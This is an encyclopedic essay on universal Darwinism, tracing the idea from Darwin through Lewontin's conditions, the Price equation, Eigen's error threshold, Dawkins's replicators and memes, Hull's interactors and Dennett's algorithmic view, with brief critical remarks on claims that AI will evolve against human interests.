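# Universal Darwinism, memetics and the idea of technological replicators

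## Natural selection as a general process, from Darwin to 1972

Universal Darwinism is the claim that variation, heredity and selection produce adaptation wherever they occur together, in biology or outside it. Its defenders have applied it to words, ideas, scientific theories, firms, antibodies and computer programs, and since 2023 several writers have used it to argue that AI systems will evolve in ways contrary to human interests. The biologist Richard Dawkins first used the name in 1983, for a conjecture about life on other planets. The idea is nearly as old as the theory of natural selection, and Charles Darwin took the first step toward it.

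In *Natural Selection*, the fourth chapter of his 1859 book on the origin of species, Darwin argued that many more individuals are born than can survive. Those with any advantage over the others, however slight, have the best chance of living and breeding, and their offspring tend to inherit it. Darwin called this preservation of helpful variations and rejection of harmful ones "natural selection". He gave the example of a country where deer have become the wolves' main prey in the season when food is scarcest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves survive best, some of their cubs inherit the build, and over many generations this produces a new variety of wolf. He added that selection would not affect variations that neither help nor harm, so these would fluctuate.

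In 1871 Darwin applied the same reasoning to language. Words vary and new ones keep appearing, but human memory is limited, so some words die out, as whole languages do. He cited the philologist Max Müller's observation that shorter and easier forms constantly gain ground, and added people's liking for novelty as another cause. He also pointed to marks of descent, such as the *m* in "I am", which repeats what the "I" already conveys and survives as a useless remnant, like a rudimentary organ. He meant all this literally, writing that the survival of favoured words in the struggle for existence "is natural selection". Words are not organisms, and they pass between speakers of any age as well as from parent to child, so Darwin's claim implies that selection does not require organisms that breed.

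### Methodical, unconscious and natural selection

Speakers choose their words without planning the language as a whole. Darwin saw the same mixture of choice and accident in animal breeding, which he discusses in the opening chapter of *The Origin of Species*. Some breeders worked to a plan, such as Sir John Sebright, who used to say that he could produce any given feather on a pigeon in three years but would need six for the head and beak. Most people who kept animals had no such plan. A man who wanted good pointers got the best dogs he could and bred from the best of those. He had no wish to alter the breed, but over centuries this practice altered it. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, kept by Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, which had been bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. The flocks looked like two different varieties, though neither man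 had intended this.

Darwin's chapter *Selection by Man*, from his 1868 work on domestication, names three kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a person sets out to change a breed towards a predetermined standard. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the less valued, without any thought of altering the breed. In natural selection, nobody needs to choose, and the struggle for existence determines which individuals leave descendants.

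According to Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, breeders had a principle of selection long before Darwin, but Darwin himself divided it into methodical and unconscious selection, and he used the unconscious kind as a bridge to natural selection. If breeds change without anyone intending it, then selection does not need an aim, and methodical, unconscious and natural selection lie along a continuum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, goes further and denies that the contrast between natural and artificial selection has any theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a part in many cases that biologists call natural.

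Selection by people and natural selection may be the same process, but they produce different results. Darwin thought that people select for their own good, while natural selection works only for the good of the creature itself. He repeated a report that more chicks of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons died in the egg than could break out, so fanciers had to help them hatch. Without that help, a wild population could not keep such a beak. Selection by people also depends on how well they can control mating, which varies a good deal between species. Pigeons can be mated for life, so breeders can keep many distinct races in one aviary. Cats roam at night and mate as they please, and Darwin noted that although people are fond of them, they hardly ever maintain a distinct breed.

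### Campbell and blind variation

Natural selection and selective breeding both require variation. Darwin wrote, "Unless profitable variations do occur, natural selection can do nothing," and he held that nobody tried to breed a fantail until a pigeon appeared with a slightly unusual tail.

In a 1960 paper, the American psychologist Donald Campbell built a general theory of knowledge around what he called blind variation and selective retention. A process produces variants, a test eliminates some of them, and storage or copying preserves the rest. Campbell treated biological evolution as one case of this process, alongside trial and error in animals, the guesses a person tries out in thought, and the growth of science. The idea also has roots outside biology. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) traces it to Alexander Bain's *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855), published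 four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

Variants are "blind" in Campbell's sense when their eventual success plays no part in producing them. Blind variants need not be random. They can have definite causes, and some can be much more likely than others. Someone who tries the keys on a ring from left to right follows a fixed order, but the trials are blind because the order has nothing to do with which key fits. Campbell insisted on blindness because a person who already knew which guess was right would not be discovering anything. To go beyond what one knows, one must at some point try things without knowing how they will turn out.

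Dean Keith Simonton notes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that more than half a century of controversy has not settled the argument, and he suspects that both sides failed to define their terms. He describes each idea by how likely the thinker is initially to produce it, how useful it is, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness. An attempt is sighted if the thinker already knows that the idea works, and blinder the less the thinker knows. Most real problem-solving presumably falls somewhere between fully sighted and fully blind, with an expert's guesses less blind than a novice's. Selection therefore explains less of the final result when the thinker knows more beforehand.

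### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin pared the theory down until hardly any biology was left in it. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, found three principles in Darwin's scheme:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to future generations.

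The three conditions for natural selection are usually called variation, differential fitness and heredity. Fitness here means the number of copies or offspring a variant leaves compared with its rivals, not its strength or health as such.

Lewontin pointed out that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parent and offspring could come from genes or from culture. He also noted that it does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total keeps rising.

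His wording needs correcting because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, the trait must be inherited but fitness need not be. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring they leave. Lewontin's later version accordingly requires heritable variation in traits, and in a passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection* he calls all three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient".

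An experiment that Lewontin described shows why natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in the rate of reproduction. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mixture that began as half mutant would be about 80% mutant after eight minutes.

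Natural selection needs all three conditions. With only the original RNA in the tube and no copying errors, the quantity grows but the composition never changes, because there is no variation to select. Without the chemical, both kinds of RNA doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mixture stays half and half despite variation and heredity. Without heredity, copies of a resistant molecule would be no more likely to be resistant than copies of any other. Resistant molecules would still be copied faster, but their extra copies would be the same mixture as the other molecules' copies, so resistance would not accumulate. Francis Darwin had already made the points about heredity and variation for livestock in *Breeds and Breeding* (1876), where he argued that there could be no breeds without heredity and no new breeds if offspring were always identical to their parents.

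Godfrey-Smith argues that heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. This is one reason he thinks selection does not require replicators, Dawkins's term for things that are copied. Being able to describe a population in these terms does not show that selection is at work in it. Lewontin showed that the principles could apply to molecules, cells, populations and species, but he complained that there was almost no direct evidence for the many theories of selection above or below the individual organism. He found it remarkable that biologists accepted them so widely.

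### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are qualitative: they indicate when a population should change, without saying by how much. In 1970 George Price, an American working on population genetics in London, published an equation that does the accounting, and he extended it in 1972. In its common form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in one individual, such as its height, or 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it lacks it. The bar means an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The number of offspring or copies an individual leaves is w, and its average is w̄. Cov(w, z), the covariance between copies left and trait, is the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the average trait among an individual's copies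 minus that individual's own trait. E is the average over the parents, so E(wΔz) averages the changes made in copying, giving more weight to parents with more copies. The first term is the part of the change due to selection, and the second is the part due to imperfect transmission.

Suppose that copying is perfect, and that half of a population has a trait and leaves 3 copies each, while the other half lacks it and leaves 1 each. The average number of copies, w̄, is 2, and the share with the trait, z̄, is 0.50. The average of w times z is half of 3, or 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.50) = 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.25. The second term is zero because copying is perfect, so the share with the trait rises by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. Counting the copies directly gives the same answer. A hundred individuals with the trait leave 300 copies and a hundred without it leave 100, and 300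 out of 400 is 0.75.

If a third of the copies made from individuals with the trait lose it in copying, Δz for those parents is −1/3, and E(wΔz) is half of 3 × (−1/3), or −0.5. Divided by w̄, that is −0.25. The two terms cancel, so the share stays at 0.50 even though selection is as strong as before, with a threefold advantage for the trait.

As a recipe for change, the three conditions are not quite sufficient. Godfrey-Smith reports an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon about twelve people who differ in wealth. Two of the four richest have two children each, two of the four poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Children resemble their parents closely in wealth, but because some end up a little poorer than their parents, the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, three individuals are tall and three are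 short. Tall individuals have more offspring on average, and tall parents have taller offspring on average, but one tall parent produces seven of the twelve offspring and only four of those seven are tall. Half the new generation is tall, as before, because heredity was weak in the parent that had the most offspring, even though it looked strong across the whole population.

Even the division into selection and transmission is partly a matter of choice. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version of the equation that relates fitness to the average trait of an individual's offspring. In the example with faulty copying, his version gives a selection term of about 0.17 and a transmission term of about −0.17, while the usual version gives 0.25 and −0.25, so the total is zero in both. The terms differ because the copying errors affect the individuals that leave the most copies, so part of the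 loss belongs to selection and transmission jointly. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to assign that part to either.

The equation also contains nothing about causes. It is an identity, so it holds for any population, whatever caused the change. If a flood kills the plants on one bank of a river, where most of the short plants happened to be growing, then height and survival covary, the first term is positive, and the average height goes up, even though being tall did not help any plant survive. Biologists call change through accidents like this drift. A trait can also spread because it tends to occur together with a different trait that does help. To exclude both cases, Godfrey-Smith adds the requirement that differences in the trait be part of the reason why some individuals leave more offspring. Calling the spread of a variant selection for that variant, in a meadow or in a culture,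 therefore requires first finding out why it spread.

### What the conditions leave open

Lewontin's list does not specify where variation comes from. Godfrey-Smith does not require it to be random, and allows that selection can act on variation already directed towards what is useful, though selection then explains less of the outcome. The theory of selection alone does not require the blind variation that Campbell needed for his theory of knowledge.

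The list also doesn't specify who or what selects. A drought, a pigeon fancier and speakers with short memories can all cause differences in copying rates, and the arithmetic is the same in each case. But the tumbler pigeon's beak suggests that the selector can matter a great deal.

The general principle of natural selection also leaves open which traits spread. A trait spreads if it gets its carriers, or itself, copied more often, and this can be bad for nearly everything else. Lewontin counted cancer as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones. In some fungi, a defective form of a particle inside the cell suppresses the normal form. It would take over, but organisms containing only the defective form die, so selection among organisms holds it in check. In house mice, he found selection at three levels. Certain gene variants get into far more than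 the expected half of a male's sperm, so they spread, although mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile. In a small population, such a variant can reach every individual, and the population then dies out.

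## Replicators, memes and universal Darwinism, 1976 to 1988

Lewontin's conditions can hold for molecules, cells, organisms and species, so they leave open which of these things adaptations benefit. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argued that adaptations benefit genes, because genes are what lasts, as copies, from one generation to the next. He based this argument on a general account of copying that starts before life existed on Earth.

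Some arrangements of atoms are common because they last, like a mountain, and others because they form often, like raindrops. Dawkins treated the survival of the fittest as a special case of this survival of stable things. He supposed that chance at some point produced a molecule, which he called the Replicator, that worked as a template for copies of itself. Its form could persist for ages, although each molecule soon broke up. Copying mistakes produced several varieties that used the same chemical building blocks, and when the blocks ran short, some varieties crowded out others.

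According to Dawkins, three properties make a variety of replicator more common. The first is longevity, since a molecule that lasts has more time to produce copies. The second is fecundity, the speed of copying, which matters more. A molecule that copies itself every hour will soon outnumber one that does so every week, even if the slower one lasts much longer. The third is copying fidelity. If two varieties are otherwise alike, but one makes a mistake in every tenth copy and the other in every hundredth, the more accurate one becomes more common, because the other loses its faulty copies and all their descendants.

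Selection favours accurate copying, so it keeps reducing the number of mistakes, which evolution needs. Dawkins saw no contradiction in this, because nothing "wants" to evolve. No copying process is perfect, so mistakes still happen, and evolution follows from them.

### The error threshold

Copying accuracy matters more for longer messages. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the German chemist Manfred Eigen had already worked out how accurate copying must be before selection can preserve a sequence.

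Take a sequence that is L units long. Suppose that it leaves σ copies for every copy that one of its mutants leaves, and that copying gets each unit wrong with probability u. A copy is perfect only if all L units come out right, and the probability of this is Q = (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL) when u is small. The original therefore leaves σQ perfect copies for every copy that a mutant leaves. If σQ is greater than 1, the original holds its place in the population. If σQ is less than 1, the original dwindles and disappears, even though it copies faster than any of its rivals. Setting σQ equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

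L ≈ ln σ / u

For a sequence that copies twice as fast as its mutants (σ = 2), with one error per hundred units (u = 0.01), the length limit is 0.69/0.01, or about 69 units. Below the limit, the original sequence settles at a share of (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1) of the population, where Q is the probability of an error-free copy. At 50 units, Q is about 60% and the share is 21%. The share falls to 9% at 60 units and reaches zero at about 69.

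The limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage σ, so faster copying is a poor substitute for accurate copying. Raising σ tenfold, from 2 to 20, moves the limit from 69 units to about 300, while cutting the error rate tenfold with σ still at 2 moves it to about 690.

This simple version assumes that all mutants copy equally slowly and never mutate back into the original. If many errors make no difference to the rate of copying, selection can maintain a longer sequence, but there is still a limit. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, quotes a 1977 paper in which Eigen and Peter Schuster called the result of exceeding this limit an "error catastrophe", an irreversible loss of the information in the original sequence. They also held that evolution is fastest at the threshold, so a population benefits from errors until they become frequent enough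 to destroy the information it has accumulated.

Lewontin's condition of heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Eigen's result shows that a weak resemblance is not enough to preserve long, exact messages.

### Selfish genes and altruistic organisms

Dawkins defined a gene as any stretch of chromosome that can last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection, a definition he borrowed from the American biologist George Williams. Sexual reproduction breaks up anything larger, and the particular combination of genes in one person lasts a single lifetime. When the body makes sperm or eggs, paired chromosomes swap segments, a process called crossing over. If this cuts each chromosome once per generation at a random point, a stretch half as long as the chromosome has a 50% chance of being split each time. A stretch 1% as long has a 1% chance,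 so it lasts a hundred generations on average.

A gene's rivals are its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Dawkins called genes selfish in a figurative sense and warned that they have no foresight or purposes. Saying that genes "try" to increase their numbers means only that the genes we find today are mostly those whose effects led to more copies of themselves.

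A gene with this property can make its carrier behave altruistically, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. For example, a rare gene might cause a woman to give up having one child so that her sister can raise three extra children. The child she gives up would have had a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, and each of the sister's extra children has a 1/4 chance. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters of one, so it spreads. With two extra children it would break even, and with one it would decline. In his review of *The Extended Phenotype* in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith described the usual method of accounting for such cases, introduced by William Hamilton, in which helping a sister to raise one additional child adds one half to the helper's "inclusive fitness".

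So the selfishness of genes does not by itself determine how organisms behave. In the example, the outcome depends on who carries copies, who receives the help and what the helper loses by giving it. Dawkins expected gene selfishness usually to produce selfish individuals, with altruism limited to special circumstances. That expectation depends on how often those circumstances arise in nature and does not follow from the definition of a replicator. He did not treat gene selfishness as a moral guide. He wrote that a society run on ruthless selfishness would be nasty to live in, and that people can learn to be generous even if their genes incline them towards selfishness.

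### The meme chapter

Dawkins devoted the last chapter of the original edition to culture. Other Darwinians had tried to explain customs by their benefits to genes, for example by suggesting that tribal religion held hunting groups together. Dawkins found such ideas plausible but did not think they could account for the great differences between human cultures. He wrote that Darwinism was "too big a theory to be confined to the narrow context of the gene".

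Dawkins's best example of culture in animals was the song of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. P. F. Jenkins had studied an island where the males shared about nine songs, and each male sang one or a few of them. By comparing fathers with sons, Jenkins showed that the birds did not inherit their songs genetically. Young males imitated their neighbours. Occasionally a bird made a mistake, such as repeating a note or leaving one out, and other young males learned the new version accurately and kept singing it for years.

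Dawkins wanted the unit of human culture to have a name that sounded like "gene", so he shortened "mimeme", which comes from a Greek root, to "meme". His examples of memes were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes, and ways of making pots or building arches. Memes spread from brain to brain through imitation in a broad sense, and their success depends on longevity, fecundity and fidelity, as it does for other replicators. He suggested measuring that success roughly by counting how often scientists cite an idea, how many people whistle a tune in the street, or how many pairs of a style of shoe the shops sell.

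The chapter's main claim is that a cultural trait may spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it helps anyone's genes. Celibacy was the clearest example. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but Dawkins supposed, for the sake of argument, that marriage takes up time a priest could spend influencing his flock. Celibate priests would then persuade more boys to become celibate priests, and the habit could persist for centuries even though the priests had no biological descendants. In the same way, he thought, the threat of hell fire helps belief in God to spread, and the two ideas have become linked because each makes the other more persuasive.

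Some of Dawkins's colleagues objected that saying belief in God spreads because it appeals to the human mind did not explain enough. They wanted to know how having a mind like that had helped genes to survive. Dawkins did not doubt that such brains had genetic advantages. But he answered that biologists explain things by their advantage to genes only because genes are replicators, and that once a second kind of replicator exists, its evolution need not benefit genes.

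Dawkins also raised difficulties himself. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" on copying fidelity, because he had put the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in his own words, changed their emphasis and blended them with other people's. By Eigen's reasoning, selection cannot preserve an idea if people alter it faster than its popularity can make up for. Dawkins suggested that the blending might be an illusion, as it is with skin colour, which seems to blend in children because many separate genes each have a small effect. He then defined the meme of Darwin's theory as whatever all the people who understand the theory have in common. This definition removes the infidelity by excluding their differences from the meme, but it leaves open whether the common part persists because people copy it from one another.

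The size of a meme was another problem. A tune might be one meme, but a symphony could be one, or four, or hundreds. Dawkins counted as a meme any part distinctive enough for people to copy on its own, such as the phrase from Beethoven's Ninth that a broadcasting station used as its call sign. Memes also lack alleles, since ideas have no fixed places to compete for. They compete for people's attention, and for radio time, newspaper columns and library shelves.

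Dawkins ended the chapter by arguing that people, unlike replicators, can foresee the results of what they do. They can agree on arrangements that benefit everyone in the long run, even where selection would favour a short-term advantage, and they can defy both their genes and their memes.

### Kinds of replicator

In his second book, *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), written for professional biologists, Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes this definition. It is broad enough to include a page that somebody photocopies, so Dawkins drew two further distinctions.

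An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, and a passive one does not. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying devices, classes DNA as active if it affects the organism by making proteins or regulating their production. A stretch of DNA that the cell never reads is passive. A photocopied page is active if its contents affect how many copies people make.

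The other distinction is between germ-line replicators, which can be the ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, and dead-end replicators, which cannot. The DNA in eggs and sperm is a germ-line replicator. The DNA in a liver cell is a dead-end replicator because, although it is copied each time the cell divides, the line ends when the body dies. Adaptations can build up without limit only in replicators that are both active and germ-line. Variants of a passive replicator may become more or less common, but only by luck or because of something else they happen to be passed on with.

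The immune system complicates the idea of a dead-end replicator. When an infection begins, B-cells, which produce antibodies, mutate at a very high rate. Those that bind to the invader multiply, and their descendants bind more and more tightly. This process fits Lewontin's conditions and produces adaptation within weeks, but it ends when the body dies. So whether a replicator is a dead end depends on how long one follows it, and cells whose lineages end with the body can still undergo selection. The process also shows that selection does not always require a low mutation rate.

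### Vehicles and interactors

Dawkins used the word "vehicle" for things, such as bodies, that replicators help to build and that help the replicators to multiply. In his view, an organism is not a replicator, even if it reproduces without sex. If an insect that lays unfertilised eggs loses a leg, its offspring will still have six, because the insect passes on its DNA but not the changes to its body.

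In his 1982 paper *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins wrote that all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA, while DNA itself is not "for" anything. Vehicles gradually became less important in his theory. A spider's web and a bird's nest lie outside the body, but they also affect which genes survive, so he counted them among the effects of genes. By 1994, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed to have coined the word "vehicle" in order to bury it.

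The American philosopher David Hull thought Dawkins had combined two roles in one concept. In a 1980 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he pointed out that Dawkins's replicators both produce copies of themselves and influence their own survival. Hull kept the word "replicator" for anything that passes on its structure in copying. He used "interactor" for something that interacts as a whole with its environment, with the result that some replicators leave more copies than others. When wolves catch the slower deer, each deer is an interactor and the genes that affect its speed are replicators.

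Unlike vehicles, interactors do not have to carry replicators inside them or develop under the replicators' direction. A single thing can be both a replicator and an interactor. For example, some gene variants get into more than half of a mouse's sperm through their own effects on sperm, without helping the mouse survive. A replicator without an interactor will not undergo selection, because nothing makes some of its variants more common than others.

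Hull used this scheme to explain science, most fully in his 1988 book *Science as a Process*. The replicators are ideas, including theories, methods, data and beliefs about what science should achieve. They pass between scientists through papers, books and conversation. The interactors are mainly scientists, who test ideas against the world and decide which to use. Scientists want credit, which they get when others use their work. They also have to build on other people's results, so they have a selfish reason to check them. Hull thought this reliance on others' results explained why scientists punish faked data more severely than stolen credit. Theft hurts the person who deserved the credit, while false data can ruin the work of everyone who uses them.

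Hull's scheme gives human choice a larger role than Dawkins's picture of memes as parasites on the brain, because scientists do the selecting. Their choices still count as selection, just as a pigeon fancier's do. But the roles of replicator and interactor don't by themselves explain why true ideas should prevail, so Hull also needed the facts about how scientists earn credit and check one another's results. In a field where people earned credit without relying on one another's results, the same kind of selection could spread popular but false ideas.

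### The 1983 essay

Dawkins wrote in 1976 that if he had to bet on one principle that held for all life in the universe, it would be evolution by the differential survival of replicators. His essay "Universal Darwinism" later argued for this principle. Life on another planet might have a completely different chemistry, but it would still have what Dawkins called adaptive complexity, meaning many parts arranged in a way that serves some purpose, such as seeing or flying, and that chance would be very unlikely to produce. In *Universal Darwinism*, a talk for the Cambridge Philosophical Society, Tim Lewens (2021) quotes the essay's central claim that nothing except Darwinian selection could explain such complexity, even "in principle".

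The argument works by elimination. Pure chance fails because the arrangement is too improbable. In *The Selfish Gene* Dawkins had compared it to shaking atoms in a cocktail shaker, which might produce a molecule of a few dozen atoms but would not produce a person in the whole age of the universe. A single enormous mutation would need the same luck all at once. Appealing to an inner drive towards perfection names the problem without solving it.

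The main rival to Darwin's theory was the theory, associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that organisms improve their organs by using them and then pass on the improvements. Dawkins argued that the theory would fail even if organisms could inherit acquired characteristics. Use can strengthen a muscle, but looking through a lens does not make the lens clearer. Where use does improve an organ, someone still has to explain why the organ improves instead of wearing out.

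Cumulative selection keeps each small improvement, so the improvements don't all have to appear at once. Suppose an organ needs 20 improvements, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given trial. The chance that all 20 appear in the same trial is 1 in 10^40. If selection preserves each improvement and they appear one after another, the organ takes about 2,000 trials. This works only if each improvement is useful by itself.

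An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative. Gary Cziko's 1995 book *Without Miracles* states Dawkins's conclusion more carefully, saying that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only scientific explanation currently available that could account for such complexity. On this version, Dawkins would have had good reason to expect natural selection on other planets, but no proof that nothing else could produce such complexity.

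His thesis is also different from the claim that selection acts on things outside biology. In the essay he starts from adaptive complexity and infers that selection produced it, whereas the theory of memes starts from copying in culture and predicts that selection will act there. Either could be true without the other. Selection might be the sole source of adaptive complexity even if genes were the only replicators in the universe, and tunes and catch-phrases might evolve by selection even if some other process could also produce an eye. So the 1983 argument does not support the idea that memes exist.

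Lewens tested the essay's thesis on examples from biology, culture and machine learning. He concluded that adaptation has always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the adapted system's history. This still leaves room for much foresight. An engineer may design a bridge on paper and get it right the first time, without any population of bridges having competed, by using knowledge from earlier trial and error and a brain that natural selection produced.

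### Whether selection inevitably follows copying

In September 2026, fifty years after his first book, Dawkins spoke at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul. The journalist Thu Vân reports that he told the audience, "Whenever a self-replicating entity exists, Darwinian selection inevitably follows." He added that the internet and modern AI algorithms are an ideal environment for memes to mutate and spread.

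In 1976 Dawkins had been more cautious, writing that other replicators would almost inevitably become the basis of an evolutionary process "provided certain other conditions are met". Lewontin's conditions show why he needed the proviso. A computer that checks each copy of a file against the original can produce a million identical copies, and selection then has no variation to act on. Even when copies differ, the differences may not affect how often each is copied, as with Spiegelman's two kinds of RNA in the absence of the chemical. Heredity can also fail, if variants do not pass on what made them successful.

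The remark can reasonably be read to mean that some selection is very hard to avoid in any large population of replicators that lasts long enough. Real copying eventually produces errors, and some errors leave a replicator unable to produce further copies, so those variants disappear. But removing broken copies only preserves what is already there. Adaptation also requires useful variants and copying accurate enough to keep them.

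The term "self-replicating" can also mislead, because even DNA needs the machinery of the cell to copy it. Memes need people or machines to copy them, and what spreads depends partly on what people choose to pass on and how they set up the machines.

In Seoul, Dawkins compared the development of AI to the origin of complex cells and human language. He thought AI might one day carry on human culture after humans were extinct. The scenario that alarmed him most was that AI would surpass people and make them obsolete. He presented these as possibilities, and the fact that something is copied is not enough to support them. A replicator may spread while harming people, as in his example of hell fire, or because people find it useful, like a good way of making pots.

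## Natural selection as an algorithm: Dennett in 1995

Dawkins claimed in 1976 that new replicators would almost inevitably start to evolve if certain other conditions held. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett found a similar conditional argument in Darwin's summary of his own theory, and he built *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) around it. Darwin needed only a paragraph of logic to show that useful variation and inheritance together must lead to natural selection. He used the rest of a long book to show that plants and animals meet those conditions.

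The Scottish naturalist Patrick Matthew published the logic of natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a book about ship timber. Once Darwin was famous, Matthew wrote to a gardening magazine to claim priority, adding that he had never thought of the principle as a discovery because it was self-evident. Dennett thought Darwin was right to collect so much evidence, since an argument that seems to follow from logic alone can fail on a detail everyone has overlooked. For example, "buy low, sell high" works for anyone who follows it, but nobody can tell in time whether today's price is low.

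Dennett called natural selection an algorithm, meaning a procedure that logically must produce a certain sort of result whenever it runs. Long division, for example, works equally well in pencil, neon lights or skywriting, a property Dennett called substrate neutrality. Each step is simple enough for a dutiful idiot or a machine, which he called underlying mindlessness. Anyone who makes no slips gets the right answer every time, which he called guaranteed results. Algorithms can also use chance. Someone dividing 326,574 by 47 might guess that 47 goes into 326 seven times, find that this is too many, and try six.

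### What a tournament guarantees

Dennett's main illustration is a knockout tournament. The organiser pairs up the players, sends the losers home and repeats this until one player remains. The draw can be on a blackboard or in a computer, running it takes no talent, and there is always a winner. Whether the winner has any skill depends on the game. If 1,024 people compete at calling coin tosses, one of them is certain to win ten times in a row, yet that person is no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. The winner of a tennis tournament, by contrast, probably plays well and would probably beat most of the others again.

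Real contests mix luck with skill. A tennis player with a 60% chance of winning each match has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of winning all ten rounds of a tournament. That is about six times her chance if every match were a coin toss, but she will still nearly always lose a match. Good players are more likely than bad ones to reach the late rounds, and the tournament guarantees only this tendency. Dennett likewise described evolutionary algorithms as interesting for what they are "guaranteed to tend to do".

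A rare variant under natural selection is in much the same position as the tennis player. Suppose it leaves 1.01 copies on average where its rivals leave 1, with the actual number varying by chance according to a Poisson distribution. It then has a 36.4% chance (e^(−1.01)) of leaving no copies, compared with 36.8% for a rival. Even in a very large population, its line has only about a 2% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if the same variant arises independently a hundred times, the chance that at least one line lasts is about 86%. Selection can therefore be reliable over many trials even though drift decides most individual cases.

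Copying errors above Eigen's threshold can remove even the tendency. Dennett accepted this, writing that evolution "goes haywire" if the mutation rate is a little too high. The conditions of competition also have to stay fairly constant. If a tournament switches from tennis to chess, then golf, then billiards, the winner need not be especially good at any of them.

The algorithm does not guarantee any particular product. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if life's history could start again, it would almost certainly not produce human beings. Dennett agreed, and compared evolution to a coin-tossing tournament, which must have a winner but not any particular one. Likewise, evolution can be an algorithm that produced people without being an algorithm for producing people.

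### Substrate neutrality and blending inheritance

Substrate neutrality, as Dennett defines it, means that the material makes no difference *as long as* it allows each step to happen exactly as prescribed. For example, long division in skywriting fails if the wind blows the first line away before the pilot finishes the second.

The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr thought he had found a counterexample, which he presented in a 1996 review of Dennett's book in the Boston Review. Dennett quoted and answered the review in *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996). Orr pointed out that evolution would soon stop if inheritance worked by blending, with the parents' contributions mixing like paints. If each child's height is exactly the average of its parents' heights and people mate at random, the variance in height halves every generation. After ten generations only about a thousandth of it is left, and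 selection has almost nothing to act on. Mendel's discovery rescued Darwin's theory, because genes from both parents stay distinct in the child and can separate again in the grandchildren. Orr concluded that natural selection needs the right kind of substrate.

Dennett replied that blending is a fault in the code, and that it would be just as hopeless in software as in living things. Mendel worked out the rules by which traits combine, and the statistician Ronald Fisher built population genetics on them in 1930, though neither man knew what genes were made of. Dennett was right about the meaning of the term, because the algorithm can run on any material that follows Mendel's rules.

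But the reply does not help anyone who wants to extend the theory to a new material. People had to investigate to learn that paint follows blending rules and DNA follows Mendel's. Orr raised the same difficulty about culture, writing that scientists know too little about how people hold ideas in their heads to conclude that cultural change must be Darwinian. Dennett answered that early population geneticists were just as ignorant about how organisms held genes. However, those geneticists had breeding experiments showing that inherited factors stay separate. A science of memes would need comparable evidence about how ideas pass between people. Writers who have relied on substrate neutrality since 2023 to extend natural selection to AI systems would need comparable evidence about those systems.

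Dennett admitted that one could treat any process as an algorithm, even waves sorting grains of sand on a beach. A description that applies so widely may explain little, but he did not think this mattered, because people will use such descriptions only where they explain something. For example, a blacksmith strengthens steel by repeatedly heating it and letting it cool. Heating partly breaks up a poor arrangement of crystals, and cooling lets the pieces settle into a better one. Programmers use the same procedure, called simulated annealing, to search for good solutions to problems unrelated to metal, and the abstract description explains why it works in both cases.

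The writer Buskes made a similar argument, using Lewontin's three conditions to argue that culture is Darwinian. A 2013 post on the blog Rationally Speaking objected that these conditions are too minimal to support this conclusion. The objection is good if "Darwinian" means that culture builds up complex adaptations as living things do, since fashions could meet all three conditions without accumulating such adaptations.

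### Cranes and skyhooks

The mindlessness of natural selection offended Darwin's early readers most. One hostile reviewer in the 1860s summed up the theory as the claim that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thought this summary was exactly right and described Darwin's great achievement.

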